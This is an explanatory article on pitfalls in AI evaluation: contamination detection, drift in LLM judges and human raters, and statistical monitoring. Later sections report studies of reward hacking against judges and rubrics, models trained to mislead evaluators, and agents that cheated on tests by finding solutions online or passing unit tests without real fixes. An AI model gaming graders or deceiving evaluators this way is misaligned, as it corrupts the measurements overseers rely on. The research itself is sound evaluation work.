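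*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more sensitive test. It adapts CoDeC, a method from *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) that requires token probabilities. The auditor asks the model for the next token at selected points in a text, then asks again after adding similar texts to the prompt. The added texts usually help a model predict unfamiliar material, but they can disrupt its recall of memorised material. The score is the share of changed predictions that went from right to wrong. In one example, 11 predictions on a patent text from the training data went from right to wrong and 2 went from wrong to right, for a score of 0.85. On an unseen patent text, 1 went from right to wrong and 10 went from wrong to right, for a score of 0.09.

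Lau and colleagues compared several methods on 11 models with known training data. The results are for whole collections of texts, which are easier to classify than single items:

| Method | What the auditor must see | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Min-K% Prob | Token probabilities | 0.60 |
| CoDeC | Token probabilities | 0.96 |
| Exact continuation | Text only | 0.73 |
| Lau and colleagues' test | Text only | 0.95 |

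All the unseen collections were newer than the models' training data, so the age of the text may have inflated these results too. Lau and colleagues argue that a change of topic or period can't easily explain why helpful context would make predictions worse. But a prediction can change from right to wrong only if it was right at first, and models predict newer text less accurately. So some of the difference between old and new collections could arise even if the models had trained on neither.

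The test was inconclusive on five commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, so they gave the expected token at about 1% of the points. The Kimi and DeepSeek models continued the text, but material they had probably seen scored about the same as material from 2026. Strong models already predict familiar text so well that added context changes few of their predictions.

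### Exposure in later stages of training

After the main training on large amounts of text, developers usually fine-tune a model on worked answers. Many then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems correctly. Traces of the main training mostly survive fine-tuning. Lau and colleagues tested five models before and after fine-tuning, and the AUC stayed the same or rose slightly in four and fell from 0.91 to 0.86 in the fifth.

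Exposure during fine-tuning is easier to hide. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on half the questions from six benchmarks, along with worked answers. A test based on the average probability of the model's answers separated seen from unseen questions with an AUC of 0.75. After brief reinforcement learning on other problems, the AUC fell to 0.61, and after 156 steps it was close to chance.

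The model kept its gains from training on the questions. It scored 45.6% on average, while a model trained on clean data in both stages scored 40.5%. The paper reports a larger remaining gain of 7.1 points, but measures it against a clean model that had no reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trace the loss of evidence to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how strongly unusual answers can change the model. When they removed clipping, the AUC fell by only 0.02. Many reinforcement learning methods use clipping, so developers can erase the evidence without meaning to.

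Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned four reasoning models on benchmark questions as the final training step. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet nearly every detection method performed close to chance. The models became more confident on both the seen and unseen halves of each benchmark, so comparing the halves showed little difference. Comparing the benchmark with questions from another source might reveal more, but differences in date and difficulty could again be mistaken for exposure.

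Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, studied questions that a model had seen only during reinforcement learning. Tests based on text probability, including Min-K% Prob, had average AUCs between 0.42 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. This makes sense because the model learns from rewards and not by copying a given text. In their method, they ask the model to solve a problem, show it the solution and ask for a different one. If the model's uncertainty follows nearly the same pattern both times, it may have settled on one rewarded path. This method had an average AUC of 0.70 for one model and 0.64 for another. Some of the underlying results rest on very few items. The AIME competition has 30 problems a year, and the model had seen half of them. With 15 problems in each group, an AUC of 0.72 has a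 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.90.

This kind of exposure may also matter less. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, adding benchmark questions to a short period of reinforcement learning did not significantly change scores.

### Exposure without benefit

A model can show clear traces of a test set without scoring much higher on it. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch with between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. A single copy noticeably raised the probability the models assigned to the reference solutions. But with up to 10 copies, they solved hardly any more problems than unexposed models did, because they still couldn't reproduce a whole solution without error. At about 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly the maximum, but they fell back to the level of unexposed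 models when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

The threshold of 100 copies probably doesn't apply to leading models. The largest model in the study had 344 million parameters, and the study's larger models gained more than its smaller ones from the same number of copies. But training on more fresh text weakened the effect, and commercial models train on a lot of it.

Exposure to test items can also raise a model's score on items it never saw. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, and its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. With about 4 reworded test items per 10,000 training examples, a rate based on their search of Olmo 3's data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. They had found no copies of MuSR itself in that data, so the experiment doesn't show how such exposure affected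 Olmo 3's published scores. A fresh test set that closely imitated MuSR would probably have missed much of this gain because the model would have improved on the new items too, as it would after practice on a test's format.

Measuring the benefit therefore requires comparing scores as well as searching for traces. Suppose an overlap search finds 40 of the 500 test items in model B's training data and none in model A's. On those 40, A gets 31 right and B gets 38, a lead of 17.5 points. On the other 460, A gets 369 right and B gets 377, a lead of 1.7 points. If B's lead would have been the same on both groups without exposure, the leak added 15.8 points to B's score on the 40 items. Those items are 8% of the test, so the leak accounts for about 1.3 points of B's 3-point overall lead. This estimate leaves out any gain that carried over to the other 460 items, as happened with MuSR.

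## When the judge or the human standard changes

Even if model B never saw the test items, its 83% is comparable with model A's 80% only if the same standard applied to both. The judge graded A's answers in January and B's in September, and it may have become more lenient. People's standards can also change, which is harder to notice because evaluators normally use human labels to check everything else.

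### How a hosted judge can change

An evaluator who uses a commercial judge sends text to an endpoint, an address on the provider's servers, and gets text back. Nothing in the reply proves which model wrote it. According to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, a provider might change the model behind an endpoint to install new software or hardware, block a newly discovered way around the model's safety rules, save money with a compressed version, or use a lighter model at busy times. The hidden instructions a provider adds to each request can also change. The version of Grok on the social network X ran with modified instructions on three occasions in 2025. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees and a bad update.

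To find out how common such changes are, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints from ten providers, and recorded the probabilities of the first token in each reply. Identical requests give slightly different probabilities, because a provider processes each request together with other people's and may use a different machine each time. The researchers therefore compared averages over 24 requests and counted only large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 were to open-weight models, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Two of those they asked didn't answer, and two declined to give details.

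This is an average of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If every endpoint changed at that rate, about 44% would change at least once between January and September. Rates differed widely between providers, though, and many of the changes may not affect grading, since the method can detect a single step of fine-tuning. The method also requires token probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter return. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that uses few tokens and needs only the model's text. It searches for prompts on which a tiny change to the model greatly changes the output, and resends them at intervals.

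With either method, an evaluator can learn that the judge has changed, but not whether its verdicts have changed. To find that out, the evaluator has to have the judge grade the same outputs again.

### What an anchor set measures

In Li's method, the current judge rescores the human-labelled anchors one at a time while it also grades new outputs. If y is the judge's score for an anchor and h is the human label, both between 0 and 1, the rescaled gap is

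g = (y − h + 1)/2

The gap is 0.5 when the judge's score matches the human label, and higher when the judge scores above the label. If the label for an answer is 0.50 and the judge gives it 0.75, the gap is 0.625. Before monitoring starts, the original judge scores every anchor, and the average gap becomes the baseline, g₀. A judge that has always scored somewhat above the labels therefore doesn't set off an alarm.

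Since the anchors and their labels are fixed, only the judge can move the average gap away from the baseline. The labels cancel out, so the change in the average gap is half the change in the judge's average score. The labels still remove some of the noise, because good answers tend to get high scores from both people and the judge. They also show whether the new judge is closer to human opinion than the old one.

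An evaluator who runs a test only once or twice a year can use model A's stored answers as anchors. Suppose the January judge accepted 400 of A's 500 answers. The September judge accepts 408 of the same 500, adding 12 that the January judge rejected and rejecting 4 that it accepted. The judge seems to have become 1.6 points more lenient, with a margin of error of about the same size when the verdicts are compared item by item. The September judge accepted 415 of model B's answers, so B leads A by 1.4 points on that judge's verdicts, instead of the 3 points obtained by using A's January score.

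### Checking after every score

A company that monitors a live product wants to check the anchors after every new score, but ordinary significance tests aren't designed for repeated checks. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one check out of 20, and 27 independent checks would give at least one false alarm 75% of the time. Successive checks share most of their data, so the risk grows more slowly, but it keeps growing as long as monitoring continues.

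Li's solution works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets, before each anchor score, that the gap will be below the baseline. The bet multiplies the money by

1 + λ(g₀ − g)

where λ is the size of the stake. The gambler may base the stake on all earlier scores but not on the next one, and can never end up in debt. If the judge hasn't changed, g equals g₀ on average, so every bet is fair and the gambler can expect no profit. In a fair game, someone who starts with 1 unit has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the game lasts. This result is called Ville's inequality. The evaluator can therefore look at the total after every bet and stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate, which is why statisticians call such methods anytime-valid.

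Suppose the baseline is 0.60 and the stake is 2. A gap of 0.50 multiplies the money by 1.2, and a gap of 0.70 multiplies it by 0.8. As long as both are equally common, the gambler gains nothing on average. If the judge becomes stricter, so that three gaps in four are 0.50, the money grows by about 8% per anchor and typically passes 100 after about 57 anchors. The judge's average score has fallen by 0.10.

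A second gambler bets that the gap will be above the baseline. Each quality the judge scores has its own pair of gamblers, so five qualities require ten gamblers. If each gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 by luck, the overall risk of a false alarm is at most 10%.

### A worse product or a stricter judge

A monitor for the product runs alongside the anchors. A cheap judge scores every output, the main judge scores a random share, and prediction-powered inference combines the two sets of scores. A separate set of bets, one for each combination of quality and topic, triggers an alarm if scores fall more than 0.05 below their normal level.

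A stricter judge can set off both alarms, since it gives lower scores to new outputs as well as to anchors. Li uses the order of the alarms to decide on the cause, with a waiting period of W outputs called the guard window:

- If neither alarm goes off, nothing has changed.
- If the anchor alarm goes off alone, before the product alarm, or at most W outputs after it, the judge has changed.
- If the product alarm goes off alone, or more than W outputs before the anchor alarm, the product has changed.

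When both alarms go off close together, the rule is to attribute them to a change in the judge, because scores from a changed judge can't support a conclusion about the product. If the product also got worse at that time, the evaluator won't find out until the monitor has a new baseline for the new judge.

If only the product has changed, the chance of blaming the judge is at most 10%, because this requires a false alarm from the anchors. The paper's conclusion states the same limit for the opposite mistake, blaming the product for a change in the judge, but the proof doesn't establish any limit for it. That mistake happens whenever the product alarm goes off more than W outputs before the anchor alarm. More anchors, more frequent rescoring and a wider guard window all make it rarer. A more sensitive product monitor makes it more common, because the monitor reacts sooner to the changed judge's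 scores.

### How well the anchors worked

Li tested the method on 1,498 chatbot answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset, which people had rated for five qualities, and on 1,498 summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, rated for four. Each simulated stream contained 1,200 outputs, with a change after the first 300, and Li ran each condition 60 times. In the main setup, the judge rescored one of 200 anchors after every five outputs. The whole system cost about 64% as much as having the main judge grade everything.

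In the first experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. The anchors detected the change in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and in 50 of 60 on TL;DR, typically about 500 outputs after it happened. A second table in the paper gives 97% for HelpSteer2, apparently because it excludes two false alarms that went off before the change. The method did not attribute the change to the product in any run. Li acknowledges that this was guaranteed, because the new judge was more lenient and the product monitor reacts only to falling scores.

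The second experiment was a harder test. The same Gemini model kept grading, but with a stricter prompt that told it to choose the lower score when in doubt. Scores fell by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR. In half of the 120 runs on each dataset, the product got worse as well. The number of runs that blamed the product depended on the guard window:

| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
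|---|---|---|
| 50 outputs | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 outputs | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 outputs | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

In seven of the ten remaining errors on HelpSteer2, the product had in fact got worse, so the verdict was half right. Results were better on TL;DR, where the prompt lowered scores more and the change therefore showed up sooner in the anchors.

The method failed when the anchor budget was too small. With 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 outputs, the judge made only about 45 anchor scores after the change, and the system detected the switch to Gemini Flash in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. When Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25, a large change, the product monitor raised an alarm first and the system wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. An engineer acting on these results would have looked for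 a fault in a product that was working normally. With 200 anchors and a rescoring every five outputs, these misattributions fell to 0 and 5 runs, respectively.

Li also ran a z-test on the same anchor scores, repeating it at the 5% level after each new score. It gave false alarms on 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of unchanged TL;DR streams, compared with 3% for the betting process on both. Li calls the repeated z-test the industry standard without citing a survey, but watching a dashboard and reacting to the first significant drop is much the same practice. Page–Hinkley, a classical change-detection method, kept false alarms to 8% on HelpSteer2 and 3% on TL;DR, but it caught the switch to Gemini Flash in only 8% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 40% on TL;DR.

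These results come from a single-author preprint, and the drift was partly simulated. Each judge scored every item once, and the runs replayed the stored scores with a switch at a point Li chose. The "version change" was a move from a larger model to a smaller one, which may differ from the unannounced updates providers make. The mathematical guarantee against false alarms doesn't depend on this setup, but the detection rates do. The product monitor was also weaker than the anchors. On HelpSteer2, it missed a real decline in 17 of 60 runs.

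### Changes that the average gap can miss

A judge can change a lot without changing its average score. If it starts scoring strong answers 0.1 higher and weak answers 0.1 lower, the average gap may stay the same. Li's anchors are also pooled across topics, so a judge that has become stricter only about computer code would change the average very little.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, examined how individual scores change when a new version of a judge replaces the old one. They used three pairs of open-weight models, whose exact versions they could fix, to score 348 machine learning research proposals, 48 of which served as anchors. The newer Qwen judge was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations of the scores. The newer Gemma judge was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the anchors, but on the other proposals the average difference was only 0.11 and could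 have been chance. That average was small because the new Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals but 0.43 more lenient on strong ones.

The Mistral judge stopped distinguishing between proposals after an update from version 3.1 to 3.2, giving 93% of them the same score. It still listed specific faults in each proposal and still separated good code from bad, so a developer who read a few of its comments or tested it on code would have noticed nothing wrong.

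If a research group had used these judges to select the best 30% of proposals, switching to the new version would have changed between 37% and 59% of the selection. Running the same version twice also changes the selection somewhat. Zhang and Yang estimate that the new version added 12 percentage points to that change for Qwen, 14 for Mistral and 35 for Gemma.

Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 test calls on anchors before using a new judge. The evaluator first checks whether more than half of the scores have the same value, which would make the judge unusable. The evaluator then checks whether the ranking of the anchors has changed more than it does between two runs of the same judge version. If it has, no formula can convert old scores into new ones, and the new judge has to rescore the old outputs. If it hasn't, the evaluator can correct the scores with a simple adjustment. The thresholds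 are provisional because Zhang and Yang settled them after seeing much of their data.

The anchors also have to resemble the outputs that the judge normally grades. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge, scores fell by 0.45 standard deviations on the 48 anchors but by 0.73 on the wider pool. The two versions disagreed on whether to pass 33% of proposals, and after an adjustment based on the anchors they still disagreed on 19%. For a frozen test of 500 answers, regrading all the stored answers with the new judge is usually cheap enough to make such adjustments unnecessary.

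### When people become harder to please

All of these checks use a fixed set of human labels, but the people who would supply new labels may have changed their minds about what counts as a good answer.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for such a change on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for one, a tie or "both are bad". The study uses 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed the same because their weights were public or their developer offered a dated version. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

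Visitors' preferences between the models were much more stable. When visitors chose one of the two answers, they picked the stronger model's about two-thirds of the time. This share showed no trend during 2024, even though "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. It had fallen by as much as 9 points in 2023, when the site had few votes and a small set of early models, but 92% of the votes come from the later period.

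A visitor rejects both answers when even the better one falls below some personal threshold. More rejections could therefore mean that thresholds have risen or that visitors look more closely for faults. They could also mean that the questions have become harder, that the companies have started running the same models differently, or that the website's design has changed. Chen and colleagues tested the last three explanations:

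| Check | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 |
| After adjusting for language, difficulty, length and other features of the prompt | 1.57 |
| Easy English questions with a single reply | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Open-weight models only | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 to 2.61 |

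Individual voters became harsher over time, so the arrival of new visitors with higher standards also can't fully explain the rise. Among 24,508 voters whom the site had recorded over at least a month, the same voter became harsher by 1.90 points a month. In the few cases where the same voter had judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, the figure was 2.30. Newcomers were 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers in their first vote for each month later that they joined. The site identified voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people who share a connection.

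Harder questions remain the most plausible alternative explanation. The prompts could change even though the models were frozen, and people who have learned what AI can do may ask more of it, even if they are new to the website. Chen and colleagues had no access to the text of the prompts. The closest they could get to repeating the same questions was to look at a group of common prompts that many visitors had entered. The rise in that group was 1.61 points a month with a margin of about 1.9, which is too uncertain to settle the matter. But the overall trend hardly changed when they adjusted for the prompt features they could measure. They calculated that hidden features that had shifted in a similar way would need to explain about 12 times as much of the variation in votes as the measured ones to account for the whole trend. A change in the voters is therefore the best explanation for most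 of the rise, though probably not all of it.

Why the voters changed is less clear. Chen and colleagues suggest that people judge answers against all their past experience of AI, so they judge older models more harshly as better ones appear. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make voters harsher in the next, which suggests that any such effect builds up slowly. But the average quality of the models rose in almost a straight line over the period, so the data can't separate its effect from that of anything else that grew at the same pace.

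This had a large effect on the site's figures. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site was 19.4% at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end. Anyone tracking only how often people found the answers acceptable would have concluded that AI had made no progress in those 15 months.

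### Removing a shared drift

If voters become harsher towards all models, an evaluator can measure the change on some models and subtract it from the results for the others. Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 unchanged models with at least 10,000 votes each. When analysed separately, 17 of them appeared to be getting significantly worse, with "both are bad" votes rising by an average of 1.40 points a month. For each model, the researchers then estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include it and subtracted that drift. The average rise fell to 0.19 points a month, although four models still had a significant trend.

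The calculation is another difference in differences. If the rejection rate for one model's pairs rises from 15% to 23%, and the rate for other unchanged pairs rises by 7 points over the same months, only 1 point is left to be explained by something specific to that model. The correction would also remove the effect of a general rise in question difficulty, so it doesn't show whether harder questions or a change in judging caused the drift. It does make the scores comparable, as long as the evaluator keeps some old models in the test.

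Fixed answers make better references than fixed models. An old model on a live website gets new questions every day, so its ratings can change even when the standard for judging hasn't. If the same answers to the same questions are rated again, only the judging can have changed.

### Labelling old outputs again

A label from 2023 records what a labeller found acceptable then. To check whether that standard still applies, an evaluator can mix a random sample of old outputs with new ones, hide the dates and system names, and ask current labellers to grade them all under the original guidelines.

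Suppose people accept 160 of 200 answers in January and 148 of the same answers in September, rejecting 18 that had passed and accepting 6 that had failed. Random inconsistency among labellers changes about as many verdicts in one direction as in the other, so the net fall of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of 4.7, suggests a stricter standard. This inference requires a random sample of answers. If the evaluator relabelled only answers that had passed, every inconsistent verdict would count as a sign of strictness.

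The new labels can completely change what an anchor set seems to show about the judge:

| Who graded the 200 answers | January | September |
|---|---|---|
| People | 160 accepted | 148 accepted |
| Judge | 162 accepted | 150 accepted |

The September judge is 5 points too strict against the January labels but 1 point too lenient against the September labels, the same error the January judge had against the January labels. The anchor alarm would correctly signal that the judge had changed, but an evaluator who responded by restoring the old judge would have an acceptance rate 7 points higher than people's current rate. Li accepts that an alarm means less once the human standard has moved, and recommends relabelling the anchors periodically.

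How often to do this depends on how fast the standard moves. If 12% of verdicts change between two rounds, a sample of 200 can reliably reveal a net shift of about 7 points. Arena's visitors took about four months to shift that much. Paid labellers with written guidelines may well change more slowly, because the guidelines define what to accept and the visitors had none, but Chen and colleagues' data can't be used to test this.

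Evaluators should keep the old labels alongside the new ones and date both. They can use the old labels to check whether today's system is better than last year's by last year's standard, and the new ones to check whether it is good enough for people now. Chen and colleagues advise evaluators to report both results. Undated labels also cause trouble in training, because a judge trained on several years of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" verdicts learns a mixture of standards that perhaps nobody ever held.

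Asking labellers which of two answers is better is a safer way to compare systems across time. A labeller who sees model A's January answer next to model B's September answer, without knowing which is which, applies the same standard to both, however strict that standard has become. This comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good enough, so Chen and colleagues suggest asking every labeller for a preference and, separately, whether each answer is acceptable. Their evidence that preferences are stable comes from people. It doesn't apply when the judge is replaced, because the new judge may rank the same answers in a different order.

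## When systems learn to satisfy the grader instead of the task

Model B's score can be too high even if neither the judge nor the human standard has changed since January. This can happen if its developers trained it on the judge's verdicts or used them to pick it from many versions. Almost every judge accepts some wrong answers, and these become more common because training and selection favour whatever the judge accepts.

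This is easiest to see with a question that a model can't solve at all. If the judge accepts a random 20% of wrong answers, one attempt has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer has the model write ten answers and submits one that the judge accepts, the chance is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, and the answer is still wrong. Reinforcement learning goes further, because it makes the model more likely to write such answers in future. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum:

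score = true quality + judge's biases + noise

Gaming occurs when training raises the bias term while true quality stays level or falls. The developers may neither intend this nor notice it.

### A higher score with lower agreement

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 80% of wrong ones (its specificity). People label 300 answers each from an older and a newer system and find 200 correct in each group. The newer system's wrong answers are more convincing, so the judge rejects only 60% of them.

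| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 190 | 190 |
| Correct answers rejected | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 80 | 60 |
| True pass rate | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Judged score | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Agreement between judge and people | 90.0% | 83.3% |

The score rises by 6.7 points with no gain in quality. Agreement falls by the same amount because all 20 extra acceptances are mistakes. Correcting the score with the judge's old error rates increases the apparent gain to 8.9 points, because the formula for an imperfect judge estimates the newer system's true pass rate at 75.6%.

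An anchor set can't reveal that a new system has learned to satisfy the grader instead of the task, because the set's outputs are older than the system and an unchanged judge grades them as it always did. An evaluator who saw steady anchor scores and a rising score for the new system would probably conclude that the system had improved.

The evaluator needs fresh human labels on the new system's own outputs, with separate figures for each system and each type of error. In the example, the number of wrong answers accepted doubles while the number of correct answers rejected stays at 10. Pooling the two systems would give 86.7% agreement, which would make the judge look slightly worse without showing why.

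Reliably detecting a fall in specificity from 0.80 to 0.60 takes about 80 wrong answers from each system. That means labelling about 240 random answers per system if a third are wrong, and about 800 if only a tenth are.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compares its judge's harmfulness scores with human ratings. Its three authors rated 150 responses from 11 trained models without knowing the model, the training stage or the judge's score. The judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.786 against 0.807). This is good evidence that the judge worked on trained models in general, but with about 14 responses per model, the sample was too small to show whether one model had learned to fool it.

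### Other reasons for agreement to fall

Agreement can also fall because the items have become harder. The items in a frozen set don't change, but a rolling test may have gained difficult ones on which both judges and people make more mistakes. The evaluator can compare the systems only on items that both answered.

A judge agrees with people less often as the two answers it compares get closer in quality. People also disagree more with each other when the answers are close, so the evaluator should measure human agreement on the same pairs. The direction of the errors also helps distinguish near-ties from gaming, because errors from near-ties should favour each system about equally often, while errors from gaming favour one.

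A change in the share of correct answers can lower agreement even if the judge's error rates stay the same. With the judge in the example, agreement would fall this way only if there were fewer correct answers, and the score would fall too. But with a stricter judge, a real improvement can raise the score and lower agreement. If the judge accepts 80% of correct answers and rejects 95% of wrong ones, a rise in the true pass rate from 66.7% to 90% lifts the score from 55% to 72.5% and lowers agreement from 85% to 81.5%. Calculating the error rates separately for correct and wrong answers shows that neither has changed.

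The judge is sometimes right when it disagrees with the labellers. An expert can settle which is right by checking the disputed answers against sources, without knowing which verdict came from the judge. In the table, the judge accepted 40 answers that the labellers rejected. If the expert sided with the judge on most of them, the newer system might really be better.

Even a confirmed fall in specificity doesn't prove that training against the judge caused it, because a more capable system may make subtler mistakes. Developers can investigate the cause by testing versions of the model saved at different points in training.

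### Proxy and reference scores during training

In such experiments, one grader supplies the proxy score, which is used for training or selection. A better grader, which has no influence on the training, supplies a reference score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the best-known early study. It used reward models, which are language models trained to predict which answer a person would prefer. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human opinion, and the proxies were models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters trained on its preferences. As the researchers optimised against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, while the reference score peaked and then fell.

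When they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gain in the reference score followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers differ from the model's usual ones (the square root of the KL divergence), and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for values up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the last d in the formula becomes log d.

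Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, the share of a proxy gain that is real is

Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise))

This share is always above zero, so quality rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise was less well behaved than assumed here or something other than noise was involved. Lucky selection alone can widen the gap between the two scores, so a falling reference score is a stronger warning than a widening gap.

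Larger proxies trained on more data gave better reference scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the turning point must also depend on how many human comparisons the proxy learned from. But the 2022 study had no human judgments of the optimised answers, so it measured how one model's scores diverged from another's.

More recent studies find the same pattern with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge checks one by one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to questions from other sources. On the medical questions, the score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On the science questions,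 the score from Sonnet had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

A constant bias in either judge would shift its curve up or down, but wouldn't make it fall while the other judge's curve rose. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Sonnet's errors could have changed as the answers changed. They also examined the criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Sonnet rejected, and found signs that the trained model had learned template-like shortcuts.

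One remedy is to leave out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. In the late stages of training, this raised the average science score from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%. But the score still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, so the method slowed the gaming but didn't stop it.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked the criteria that the training judge had newly credited at regular intervals, and counted a credit as wrong if all three models on a reference panel rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel's majority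 on 83% of medical criteria, which gave little warning that its share of wrong credits would rise.

A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics. When they judged overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% covered errors or unwanted content.

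These results suggest that human labellers should do more than apply the judge's rubric. If they follow the same incomplete rubric, they may agree with the judge on every criterion and still miss the decline. An evaluator can ask them for an overall rating before showing them the rubric. The panel in this study was made up of models. They agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, but they may share weaknesses with the judges.

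An experiment with known answers comes closest to the worked example. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen3 model on its own verdicts about its answers to GSM8K arithmetic problems. The judge had no answer key, but Zhou did:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that are correct | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 65% | 91% |

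The judge accepted about 96% of correct answers both before and after, but its agreement with the answer key fell from about 48% to about 25%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the judge's error didn't grow, which suggests that rewarding the judge's approval caused the growth.

Adding judges was far less effective than requiring a judge to commit to its own answer before using the one under review. A panel of models from three companies that accepted an answer only if every model agreed still accepted 55% of wrong answers after training, up from 44%. A judge required to commit to its own answer accepted about 1% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution.

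The size of the effect won't carry over to most tests. Zhou had the model answer without written reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. With written reasoning, accuracy was about 84% before training, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy was 9 points after training. A judge that has the reference label, like the one grading models A and B, is also much less likely to make this kind of mistake.

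People can fall for convincing wrong answers too. Zhou cites research by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead human evaluators. If both the judge and the labellers accept a wrong answer, their agreement stays high, so labellers need enough time and reference material to check the content.

### Programs as graders

In tests of coding and computer-use agents, the grader is often a program instead of a language model. The program may run unit tests on the agent's code or check whether a server has reached a certain state. It is more consistent than a language model, but it checks only what its author thought to check.

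The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, searched records of its past tests for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define this as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it. They distinguish "solution contamination", in which an agent finds the answer during the test, from "grader gaming", in which it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. The figures are lower bounds:

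| Test | What agents did | Runs passed by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the unit tests without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (software vulnerabilities) | Achieved the required effect without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

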